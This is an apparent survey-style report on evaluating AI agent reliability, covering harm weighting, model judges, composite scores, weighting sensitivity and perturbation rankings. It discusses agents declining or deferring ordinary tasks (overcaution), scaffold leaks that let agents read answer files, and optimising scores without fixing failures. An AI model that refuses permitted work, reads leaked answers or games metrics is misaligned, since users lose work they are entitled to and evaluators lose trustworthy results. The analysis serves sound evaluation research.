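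Among failures caused by altered data, 58% appeared only two or more steps later. Of all the failures that spread beyond the step where they began, 82.9% lasted until the end and the rest were corrected along the way.

A wrong answer can do harm if the person who receives it acts on it, even though it changes no records and so looks like a safe failure by the definition of side effects. In functional safety, exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* calls a fault "detected" if automatic diagnostics find it and "revealed" if people find it through inspection, periodic testing or normal use. For agents, a wrong result should count as a safe failure only if the agent reports the problem or somebody checks the work before using it. Evaluators can measure self-reporting by counting the failed trials that the agent reported as failed.

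### Who decides what counts as harm

A severity weight is a judgement about how much a failure harms someone, and the people who set it are rarely the ones harmed. A company may consider a double charge minor because it can issue a refund in ten minutes, but the charge may cause the customer to miss a rent payment. Rabanser and colleagues chose their own weights. Levy and colleagues asked ten senior people at companies about unacceptable behaviour, recent failures and necessary safeguards, and used the answers to choose six types of rule.

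Tying weights to how hard the damage is to undo can make them less arbitrary. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey, bases severity on reversibility. A wrong entry that someone can correct takes only time to fix, while a deleted record may be gone for good. The survey also keeps risk separate from token use and money, since an irreversible action can use very few tokens. Li's count of duplicates avoids weights, but it counts a duplicate email the same as a duplicate card charge.

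Evaluators must also decide whether a risky action counts as harm when nothing goes wrong. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) asked models to choose one action after a timeout, then worked out its effect in three equally weighted situations: the original request had failed, was still in progress, or had succeeded without yet being visible. A retry without protection is harmless in the first situation but creates a duplicate in the other two. A test that used only the first would record the retry as a success. Compliance scores are similar, because an agent that skips an identity check breaks the rule even if the caller is genuine.

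Rabanser and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, read each record of an agent's work and judge violations and their severity. They list this as a limitation and plan to add human-validated checks. The judge's instructions define a score of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example, but the published procedure treats scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. A data leak scored 7 therefore gets a weight of 0.5, which may partly explain why most violations in the study appeared mild.

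Judge errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 2% of trials, and the judge catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of clean trials. The judge will flag 6.7% of all trials, and only about a quarter of those flags will be correct. An agent with no violations would still appear to break the rule in 5% of trials. People can remove most of the false alarms by reviewing every flagged trial, but they also need to check a sample of unflagged trials for missed violations.

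*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* used a stricter procedure. Claude Opus 5 and two experienced researchers judged each result, which counted as correct only if the model and the researchers agreed that it was correct. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the eight models tested, so it could have favored itself. The researchers could overrule it if it graded its own results too generously, but they could not restore a mark that it had wrongly denied to another model. The judge did not know which model it was grading, which makes such a bias less likely.

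Harms that leave a countable trace, like Li's duplicated charges, don't need a judge because a program can compare what happened with what should have happened. Model judges are more useful for harms without such a trace, like a misleading statement to a customer.

### Whether harm scores favour agents that refuse

An agent that declines every request has a harm rate of zero, so a harm score published alone favours agents that do too little. In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna could always retry safely with the original idempotency key, but the prompt also showed an invalid key. When the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", the model retried safely in 39 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an "unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", the model retried safely in 22 of 40 and left the other 18 unresolved. The model created no duplicates with either wording, so a count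 of duplicates would rate the two equally. *Render Before Reading* similarly reports trials with no successful attacks in which the agent often put off financial tasks whose instructions were incomplete.

Evaluators can answer the objection by publishing the share of trials that end in each of the four outcomes, because refusals then appear as safe failures and lower the completion rate. They can also include tasks the agent should decline. Liu and colleagues mention a benchmark, AgentAbstain, that pairs tasks where an agent should act with variants where it should not. An agent that refuses everything would fail one task in each pair.

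An agent is sometimes right to refuse a task. At a harm cost of 10, B scores −0.70, so a company would be better off with an agent that did nothing. Calling an agent overcautious for declining such tasks would be wrong.

Safe failures also have drawbacks that the score above leaves out, since someone has to finish the work and the customer has to wait. If each safe failure cancels out s successes and F is the share of trials that end that way, the score becomes S − cH − sF. A hands over 25% of its tasks and B hands over 5%, so A is better only when c is greater than 1 + 2s. If a handover cancels out half a success, a harm must cancel out more than two successes for A to be better.

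## One composite score or a profile of separate scores

An evaluator who uses repeated trials, variants, severity levels and harm counts can end up with a dozen numbers for one agent. A composite score combines them into one number with chosen weights, while a profile lists them side by side. The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues does both, so its results show what an evaluator gains and loses by combining the numbers.

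### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

The study uses four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Three of them, consistency, robustness and safety, came up in earlier sections. The fourth, predictability, is how well an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. The researchers measure it by asking the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task.

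| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs get the same result | 11.1% |
| Consistency | Trajectory, distribution | Whether runs use the same mix of actions | 5.6% |
| Consistency | Trajectory, sequence | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 5.6% |
| Consistency | Resource | Whether runs use similar time, money and calls | 11.1% |
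| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 11.1% |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool fields change | 11.1% |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded | 11.1% |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | 0 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | 0 |
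| Predictability | Brier | Calibration and discrimination together | 33.3% |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0 |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. The two trajectory metrics count as one component because they would otherwise make up half of the consistency score. Robustness is the average of its three metrics.

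Predictability is the Brier score alone, since it already reflects the other two metrics. If cᵢ is the agent's confidence on task i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score over T tasks is

1 − (1/T) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 on a task it solves and 0.81 on a task it fails.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because severe violations are rare and an average would hide them. Their formula gives a safety score of 0.99 to an agent that causes a catastrophe on 1% of tasks and breaks no rule on the rest. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, all 15 agents have a higher safety score than overall score. Adding safety at equal weight would therefore raise every agent's total, including that of an agent that occasionally deletes a database. The researchers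 instead treat safety as a hard constraint and acknowledge that the overall score is incomplete without it.

### How the study ran

The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted the 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after the audit, with five runs per task at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Tool calls failed 20% of the time, and the changes to data formats were of medium strength.

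The final version corrects the formula for outcome consistency. The preprint divided the sample variance of a task's K runs by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate. For pass-or-fail results, that ratio is K/(K − 1) whenever the runs disagree, so the score was negative and the formula reset it to zero. An agent that solved a task four times in five therefore scored 0, but it scores 0.36 under the corrected formula, (2p̂ − 1)². With five runs, agent B would average about 0.33 on clean tasks under the old formula and 0.49 under the new one. Princeton HAL's documentation gives the old formula, and scores computed with it are not comparable with the corrected ones.

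The researchers also closed three leaks in the GAIA scaffold that had let agents open a file containing the correct answer, read the benchmark's name in a file path, and visit websites that host the answers.

### What it found

Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months of releases. Its gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier than GAIA's open-ended web searches do.

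Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. Recent models were clearly better calibrated, meaning they estimated their overall success rate more accurately. Their discrimination, or ability to pick out the tasks they would fail, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

Most models kept nearly all their accuracy under tool faults and format changes. On the dashboard, eight of the 15 agents have a fault score of 1.00, and 12 score at least 0.95. Three weak agents account for almost all the spread in fault scores. Rewording best separates the 12 agents that score at least 0.95 on faults, with scores from 0.80 to 0.96. It hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent that misreads a GAIA question can end up running a different web search.

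The reliability gains look small partly because of the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and is already above 0.9 for most agents, so it has little room to rise. The most accurate agent is 63 points more accurate than the least accurate one, but its overall reliability is only 0.16 higher. Still, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents, so more accurate agents do tend to score as more reliable.

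Much of that correlation comes from predictability, which correlates with accuracy at about 0.93. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the Brier score depends on accuracy when agents are overconfident. An agent that always claims 90% confidence would score 0.83 if it solved 80% of tasks and 0.43 if it solved 30%. The dashboard's predictability scores span a similar range, from 0.43 to 0.84. A weak agent could still score well if its confidence matched its accuracy. If it solved 30% of tasks and always claimed 30% confidence, it would score 0.79.

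The researchers list other limits. They tested two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold could give a different profile. Their choice of metrics and their way of combining them are subjective. Running at temperature zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

### Why people want one number

Readers often can't tell from a profile which of two agents is better. The dashboard's top six agents form 15 pairs, and one agent does at least as well as the other on consistency, predictability and robustness alike in only four of them. Ranking the agents in the other 11 pairs requires a rule for trading one dimension against another, and a composite makes that rule explicit.

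A composite also shows trends that would be hard to see in a dozen separate lines. The study's main claim, that reliability lags behind accuracy, needs a single measure of reliability. Averaging also reduces noise. If three scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.05, the standard error of their average is about 0.03. A developer who compares two versions on a composite also makes one comparison instead of twelve.

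Buyers and managers want one number they can put in a table. If nobody supplies a composite score, they will probably choose their own number, and it is likely to be clean accuracy alone, which gives every other metric a weight of zero.

The same simplicity tempts developers to optimise for the composite itself. Rabanser and colleagues warn that people can optimise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and a composite makes this easier because a developer can raise it through whichever component takes the least work to improve. The separate dimensions they report give more specific guidance, for example by showing that calibration is improving while consistency is not.

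### What an average can hide

An average lets strength on one metric make up for weakness on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this can happen with any weighted average. If one system scores 0 on a critical metric of weight w and 1 on every other metric, its total is 1 − w. A second system that scores b on every metric totals b. Whenever b is below 1 − w, the first system ranks higher, although it fails completely on the critical metric.

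Prompt robustness has a weight of one-ninth in the Princeton score. An agent that failed every reworded task but was perfect on everything else would score 0.89, ahead of the best agent on the dashboard at 0.87.

Real cases are milder. The agent that ranks first overall is tenth on prompt robustness, at 0.84. The third-ranked agent has the highest accuracy, but its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 means that its confidence separates successes from failures no better than chance. Despite its overall rank, that agent would be a poor choice for a company that planned to send low-confidence answers to its staff.

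Scores near the ceiling also dilute the remaining differences between agents. The first and sixth agents are 11 points apart on rewording (0.84 against 0.95). Averaging in the two nearly saturated robustness metrics reduces the gap to two points, and the rewording difference by itself moves the overall score by only 1.2 points. Adding another perturbation that all models already handle well would dilute the difference further.

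The right weights also depend on the job. A coding pipeline needs identical results from identical inputs, while a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues use equal weights by default and advise users to change them, or to drop dimensions that conflict with the intended use.

### Ways of combining scores

Suppose one agent scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 on three metrics and another scores 0.80 on all three.

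| Rule | Uneven agent | Even agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.767 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The rules also reward different improvements. Adding 0.05 to any of the uneven agent's scores raises the arithmetic mean to 0.817. The geometric mean rises to 0.792 if the weak score improves but only to 0.780 if a strong one does. The minimum rises only if the weak score improves. A developer optimizing the arithmetic mean can therefore ignore the weakness, while one optimizing the minimum has no reason to work on anything else.

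The geometric mean works better for metrics on different scales, because multiplying one metric by a constant for every agent leaves the ranking unchanged. However, a single zero makes the whole score zero, and zeros do occur. For example, Gemini 4 Argon had a pass^8 of 0% on Bank-World's single assignments. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), a composite that rates how efficiently organisations use AI tokens, raises every normalised metric to at least 10⁻⁹ before multiplying. The limit matters for any agent with a zero. An agent with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0 would get about 0.001 with a limit of 10⁻⁹ and 0.21 with a limit of 0.01.

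*The Token Efficiency Index* reports the arithmetic and geometric means together, because a large gap between them indicates that strong metrics are offsetting a weak one in the arithmetic score. The two means often agree. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates countries on an unrelated subject, found a rank correlation of 0.982 between them, and switching from one to the other moved countries by about one place on average.

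Using the minimum as the overall score works only if a given score means the same thing on every metric, which is not the case in the Princeton study. A robustness of 0.85 is among the lowest on the dashboard, while a consistency of 0.84 is the highest. All 15 agents score higher on robustness than on the other two dimensions, so robustness would never affect the minimum. Rescaling each metric to the range of scores that agents actually achieve would solve this, but an agent's score would then change whenever someone added a new model to the comparison.

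### How far changed weights move ranks

*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) rates 50 agents with a composite of benchmark performance (35%), adoption (25%), community sentiment (20%) and the health of the surrounding software project (20%). None of these components measures robustness, but the study tests its weights more thoroughly than most. When the researchers raised or lowered one weight by 10 points and spread the difference over the others, no agent moved by more than one rank.

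Dropping a whole factor had a much larger effect. For the 11 agents with published results on SWE-bench Verified, the composite had a rank correlation of 0.03 with those results. Without adoption the correlation was 0.57, and with benchmark performance alone it was 0.95. Gao and colleagues caution that these 11 are unrepresentative, because several are closed products with no public downloads to count. OpenAI's Codex gets zero for adoption for that reason. Its published composite score is 0.464, compared with 0.585 for Cline, an open-source coding agent. If adoption is left out and the other weights rise in proportion, Codex scores 0.62 and Cline 0.60, so counting missing data as zero matters more here than any weight.

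Shifting a weight of δ from one metric to another changes an agent's composite by δ times the difference between its two scores. Two agents can therefore swap places only if that difference is not the same for both. For example, *StoreBench* (2026) ranks seven models on running an online shop, using a composite that gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. Moving 20 percentage points from business results to reliability leaves the top four models and the last one in place. The published totals imply that the models rank nearly the same on reliability as on business results, so this change in weights has little effect on the order.

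The exception is a pair in the middle, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Flash leads by 0.014 under the original weights, but Sol leads by 0.011 when reliability counts for 40%. The order changes when the weight on reliability passes about 31%. As with the cost of one harm, readers don't have to agree on an exact weight if the crossover is published.

The Princeton scores are more sensitive. An evaluator could reasonably weight the eight metrics in the overall score equally instead of giving each dimension a third, which would reduce the Brier score's weight from 33.3% to 12.5%. The last column of the table shows the resulting overall scores, calculated from the dashboard's rounded scores.

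| Rank on the dashboard | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Published overall | Eight metrics weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 49.9% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 13 | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 14 | 27.9% | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

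With different weights, the top two agents swap places, and the agent in 14th place rises to 10th, although it solves only 27.9% of tasks. The original weights rank it lower mainly because it is badly overconfident. Either position is defensible, but a reader who sees only the overall score can't tell which weakness led to the agent's rank.

A composite score also depends on choices other than its weights. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive psychology experiments, the models ranked in the same order under four different weightings, but the second to fourth places depended on which sessions the researchers counted. Testing only the weights would have made the ranking look more stable than the data support.

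### Minimums instead of a total

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for agents in banks and other financial firms. It is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, and its co-authors include a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. The metrics stay separate, and the firm sets a minimum for each one, called a floor, before the test runs begin. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance.

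A profile covers one deployed agent, including its tools, credentials and settings, because the same model poses a different risk with read-only access than with permission to move money. It specifies how independently the agent works, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. The draft's example is an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime. The agent may read case files, write a draft report and recommend a decision, but it may not close a case or contact a customer. Its floors, or minimum requirements, include never attempting a prohibited action and never inventing facts in a draft report. The profile is valid for one month, or until the model, tools or controls change materially.

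Hsu and colleagues do use a minimum to summarise the quality of the evidence. They mark each of the four parts of the claim as asserted by the firm, tested by the firm or tested by an independent assessor, and the headline level is the lowest of the four. The minimum makes sense here because the levels mean the same thing for every part, unlike scores on the Princeton dimensions.

Minimum scores for each metric prevent a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another, but they require choosing thresholds instead of weights. The draft requires the agent to recognise requests outside its remit "above the mandatory threshold" but doesn't specify the threshold or report any test results. It lists the number of repeat tests as an open research question.

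How strict a floor is depends largely on the number of trials. An agent that attempts a prohibited action in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of passing a zero-tolerance floor in 100 trials and a 5% chance in 300, so a firm could make the floor easier to pass by testing less. When the floor is a minimum score, noise can instead make a good agent fail. An agent with a 95% chance of clearing each of eight independent floors clears all eight only 66% of the time. More runs reduce both errors, so each floor should specify a sample size as well as a level.

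A report can also use both floors and a composite score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends using a composite only to rank the systems that meet every floor. An agent that failed all reworded tasks would then drop out before any averaging. The composite is still useful for comparing agents that pass, because the floors cannot separate them.

### What a breakdown by perturbation costs

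The most detailed profile gives a separate result for each perturbation, which can show patterns that an average hides. For example, Xu and colleagues found that most of the performance loss on Toolathlon came from removing information from the user's request. However, each separate result is based on fewer trials than the average.

The breakdown covers five models, 12 kinds of edit and two benchmarks, which makes 120 cells with 25 perturbed runs each. For an agent that succeeds about 60% of the time, the standard error of a cell's success rate is 9.8 points. A drop from the success rate on 25 clean runs has to reach about 27 points to be significant at the 5% level, ignoring the pairing of tasks.

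With 120 cells, about six would pass that test by chance even if no edit had any effect. For one model on one benchmark, the chance of at least one false alarm among 12 independent cells is 46%. Dividing the 5% level by 120 (the Bonferroni correction) removes most false alarms but raises the drop needed to pass to about 49 points, so the test would detect only the most damaging edits.

Chance also makes the worst cell look worse than it is, as it does for worst-case scores. If an agent's true success rate is 60% under all 12 edits, the lowest of its 12 observed rates will average about 44%. A developer who tried to fix that apparent weakness and tested again would probably see an improvement even if the fix did nothing.

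Rabanser and colleagues' mix of seven fault types can leave too few faults of each type to score separately. If an agent runs five times on each of the 26 τ-bench tasks and makes ten tool calls per run, about 260 of the 1,300 calls meet a fault, but the wrapper's retries resolve most of them and only about 27 reach the agent. Around eight of those are timeouts, and on average fewer than one is an empty reply, which makes up 2% of the mix. A separate score for each fault type would be almost meaningless at this scale. An evaluator who wants one should inject each type on its own, at a rate high enough for the agent to meet it in most runs.

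Grouping cells reduces the standard error without additional runs. Xu and colleagues' 12 edits alter four kinds of input, and pooling the three edits to each input gives 75 runs per group, with a standard error of 5.7 points. But each group then mixes deleted information, added clutter and false statements, which may need different fixes.

A second round of testing, like the two-stage design for variants, avoids that mixing. Running the agent 100 more times on the worst edit, and excluding the original 25 runs from the estimate, gives a standard error of 4.9 points. Testing all 12 edits to the same precision would take 1,200 runs.

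## How the choice of metric reorders agents

Agent A is better than agent B on some metrics and worse on others. The table collects their scores from the earlier sections. The last three rows assume that A does harm on 5% of clean trials and B on 15%.

| Metric | A | B | Leader | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 | B | B solves more tasks on average |
| Perturbed accuracy | 0.60 | 0.65 | B | B's lead is larger than its extra loss |
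| pass@3, clean | 0.70 | 0.992 | B | Retries help B and never help A |
| All ten clean tasks in one run | 0 | 0.107 | B | A always fails three of them |
| Worst rate | 0.50 | 0.60 | B | A always fails five tasks under some condition |
| Relative degradation, rewording only | 14.3% | 12.5% | B | Both lose 10 points, B from a higher start |
| Absolute drop, rewording only | 10 points | 10 points | Tie | Equal losses |
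| Worst condition | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie | Tool faults cancel B's lead |
| pass^3, clean | 0.70 | 0.512 | A | A repeats its successes |
| Outcome consistency, clean | 1 | 0.36 | A | A repeats its successes and its failures |
| Worst outcome | 0.50 | 0.336 | A | B gets three chances to fail |
| Absolute drop, both perturbations | 10 points | 15 points | A | Tool faults cost B twice as much |
| Relative degradation, both perturbations | 14.3% | 18.75% | A | Tool faults cost B twice as much |
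| Effective robustness | −1.4 points | −7.1 points | A | The baseline predicts more from B |
| Harm rate | 5% | 15% | A | Assumed |
| Safe failure fraction | 83% | 25% | A | Follows from the assumed harm rates |
| Clean success minus harm rate | 0.65 | 0.65 | Tie | One harm cancels one success |

The metrics rank the agents differently mostly because each agent's successes are spread differently over the tasks. Agent A succeeds on the same tasks every time, so its score doesn't drop when a metric requires repeated success. Agent B succeeds sometimes on every task, so it does well when one success is enough or when only the average counts.

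### When two agents can swap places

If one agent is at least as likely to succeed as another on every task under every condition, it leads or ties on every metric that never falls when success becomes more likely. These metrics include accuracy, pass@k, pass^k, the worst-case scores and the area under a severity curve. Two of them can rank a pair of agents in opposite orders only if each agent is more likely to succeed than the other on some task under some condition. On clean tasks, A is better on tasks 1 to 7 and B is better on tasks 8 to 10.

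Measures of loss and consistency can rank an agent below one that solves fewer clean tasks and fewer variants. An agent that solves 95% of clean tasks and 80% of variants is better for every user than one that solves 50% and 45%, but its absolute drop is 15 percentage points, compared with 5 for the weaker agent.

B leads A at k = 1, but A leads on pass^k from k = 2 onward, because A's pass^k stays at 0.70 while B's is 0.8^k, which is 0.64 at k = 2. When k is very large, the agent with more tasks that it never fails leads on pass^k, and the agent with more tasks that it can solve at all leads on pass@k. A has seven tasks that it never fails and B has none, so A leads on pass^k. B can solve all ten tasks and A can solve only seven, so B leads on pass@k.

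Agents can also swap ranks when their severity curves cross. The curves of agents X and Y cross at about level 1.4, with X ahead at milder levels and Y ahead at harsher ones, so testing at only one level can put either agent first, depending on the level chosen.

### Order by success and order by robustness

People who say that perturbation changes a ranking may mean either that the agents with the highest clean accuracy no longer have the highest perturbed accuracy, or that the order of agents by how much accuracy they lose changes from one test to another.

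A short identity shows why these can have different answers. If C is an agent's clean accuracy, P its perturbed accuracy and D its absolute drop, then for agents 1 and 2

P₁ − P₂ = (C₁ − C₂) − (D₁ − D₂).

The agent that leads on clean tasks loses its lead under faults only if its drop exceeds the other agent's by at least the clean gap. If B leads A by 10 points on clean tasks and tool faults lower B's success rate by 10 points more than A's, they tie. When clean gaps are wide and drops are small, ranking by success under faults gives almost the same order as ranking by clean success. Ranking by drop is less stable, because drops within a point or two of each other can change places by chance.

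### How far chance moves a score

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by repeating whole benchmark runs. The standard deviation of one run's score over 500 tasks was between 0.7 and 1.8 points across their 12 configurations, with a median of 1.5. To detect a true gap of Δ points between two agents, an evaluator needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each agent, where σ is that standard deviation. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With σ = 1.5, this comes to two runs for a 5-point gap, nine for a 2-point gap and 36 for a 1-point gap.

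Comparing two agents' drops takes twice as many runs per condition, because it involves four noisy scores instead of two. Detecting a 2-point difference between drops would take about 18 clean runs and 18 perturbed runs of each agent.

A single run can easily misrank two agents with similar average scores. In the R2E-Gym scaffold, the coding models Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.9% and 34.4%. If each were run once, DeepSWE-preview would score higher about 41% of the time.

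Other reversals are too large to be chance. DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B trained further as a coding agent. In R2E-Gym, it led Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the temperatures their developers recommend (34.4% against 23.9%), but trailed it by 3.1 points at temperature zero (19.2% against 22.3%). The standard error of the 3.1-point gap, over ten runs of each model, is about 0.7 points. The ranking by success rate can therefore depend on a setting that many reports mention only in passing.

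### Coding agents on rewritten code

Mahmud and colleagues tested both kinds of order. They ran four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE agent is a single agent in a simple loop, while OpenCode can hand work to subagents. There were 54 bug-fixing tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each model in each scaffold attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten variants, for 17,280 runs in total.

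Each variant combined three of 14 kinds of rewrite. These targeted about 7% of the lines of code in a typical task. To check that the rewrites preserved behaviour, the researchers applied each kind to three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same results as before.

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Average clean success | Average loss | Largest loss | Order by success after rewriting |
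|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points | MiniMax, 2.7 | Unchanged |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 points | Qwen, 5.5 | Unchanged |
| mini-SWE agent | Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points | Opus, 6.7 | Unchanged |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points | Kimi, 4.2 | MiniMax and Qwen swap |

The ranking by success rate stayed the same in three of the four panels. In the fourth, MiniMax and Qwen swapped places, but they had been only 0.2 points apart on the original code, a difference of one success in 520 runs. The researchers sampled only tasks that Opus had already solved, which probably made its position more secure.

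Ranking the models by size of loss gives a very different order. Each of the four has the largest loss in exactly one panel. On Verified, Qwen lost the least in mini-SWE agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode. On Pro, Opus lost the most in mini-SWE agent and the least in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and tasks, not of the model alone.

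Chance explains part of this pattern. The agents did worse on rewritten code in 13 of the 16 combinations. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The average loss is therefore probably real, though the combinations share tasks and models and are not independent. The 95% interval for the loss excludes zero in only 6 of the 16 combinations.

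If every Verified task run in OpenCode had the same 81% chance of success, the standard error of one loss would be 2.3 points. The true standard error is probably nearer 1.5, because many tasks gave the same result in clean and perturbed runs. Two losses would then have to differ by about four points to be distinguishable.

By that standard, one model stands out in each of two panels. Qwen lost five points more than MiniMax in OpenCode on Verified, and Opus lost 6.7 points in mini-SWE agent on Pro, where the other three averaged 0.3. The order in the other two panels could be due entirely to chance. The four losses in mini-SWE agent on Verified range from 0.2 to 2.7 points, and those in OpenCode on Pro must all lie between 2.0 and 4.2. Kimi's last place in OpenCode on Pro is therefore weak evidence that it is fragile.

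Qwen's change from 0.2 to 5.5 points between scaffolds probably isn't just noise, but it is one of the most extreme comparisons in the study, and such comparisons tend to shrink when repeated. Three tasks account for most of Opus's loss. Single tasks can also improve after the rewrite, as when MiniMax's solve rate on one task in OpenCode rose by 55 points.

The study's claim that the simpler scaffold is more robust is also uncertain. Mini-SWE agent lost less accuracy than OpenCode on both benchmarks, but only by 0.5 points on Verified and 1.8 on Pro, and averaging over four models would give each of these gaps a standard error of about one point. Even if the advantage is real, OpenCode still solved slightly more of the rewritten Pro tasks (75.7% against 74.5%), so a user with similar tasks would do better with OpenCode.

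Ranking by cost produces another order. On Verified, MiniMax in OpenCode's success rate fell only 0.5 points, but its successful runs cost 22.9% more on rewritten code, the largest increase of the eight combinations. Opus in mini-SWE agent had the smallest increase (4.0%).

In some of the failures Mahmud and colleagues read, harmless rewrites misled the agent. In one, Opus searched the code for a keyword from the bug report and found decoy lines containing the same word. In another, Kimi blamed a failing test on a string that the rewrite had split in two, and submitted its incorrect fix.

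### Rank correlation and web agents

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same agents agree. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of agents and dᵢ is the difference between agent i's places in the two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. (When agents tie, each gets the average of the places they share, and the formula needs a small correction.)

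Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, provide a full table to try it on. They built ten websites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar, and gave eight models 149 tasks on them. Each model attempted every task once on the clean site and once under each of six perturbations:

- distorted layouts
- cluttered page code
- actions that fail 35% of the time
- pop-ups
- buttons that need a double click, with a notice explaining this
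- the same buttons without the notice

The score is the share of intermediate checkpoints the agent passes. Human testers passed every checkpoint under every condition, so the tasks remained solvable.

The perturbed scores in the table are averages over the six perturbations. In the last three columns, place 1 is the best score or the smallest drop.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Drop | Place, clean | Place, perturbed | Place, drop |
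|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | 48.2 | 13.2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 46.3 | 13.0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | 39.4 | 16.1 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 | 13.2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | 38.3 | 14.4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | 33.3 | 13.4 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 34.6 | 8.4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

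The squared differences between the models' clean and perturbed ranks add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/504, or 0.90. Only 3 of the 28 pairs of models switch order. The ranking by clean score and the ranking by drop in score have a rank correlation of −0.19, and the model with the lowest clean score has the smallest drop.

The ranking by drop also changes with the perturbation. Of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop under distorted layouts (13.4 points) and the smallest when buttons needed a double click, with an explanation on the site (16.0 points). The two rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.01.

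Any of the three swaps in success could be due to chance. If these tasks are as variable as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, chance would move a single run's score by about 2.7 points with 149 tasks instead of 500. The gap between two clean scores would then have a standard error of almost four points, while the clean gaps in the three swapped pairs are 0.5, 2.5 and 3.7 points. Partial credit for checkpoints may reduce the noise somewhat, but probably not enough to show which agent in each pair is better.

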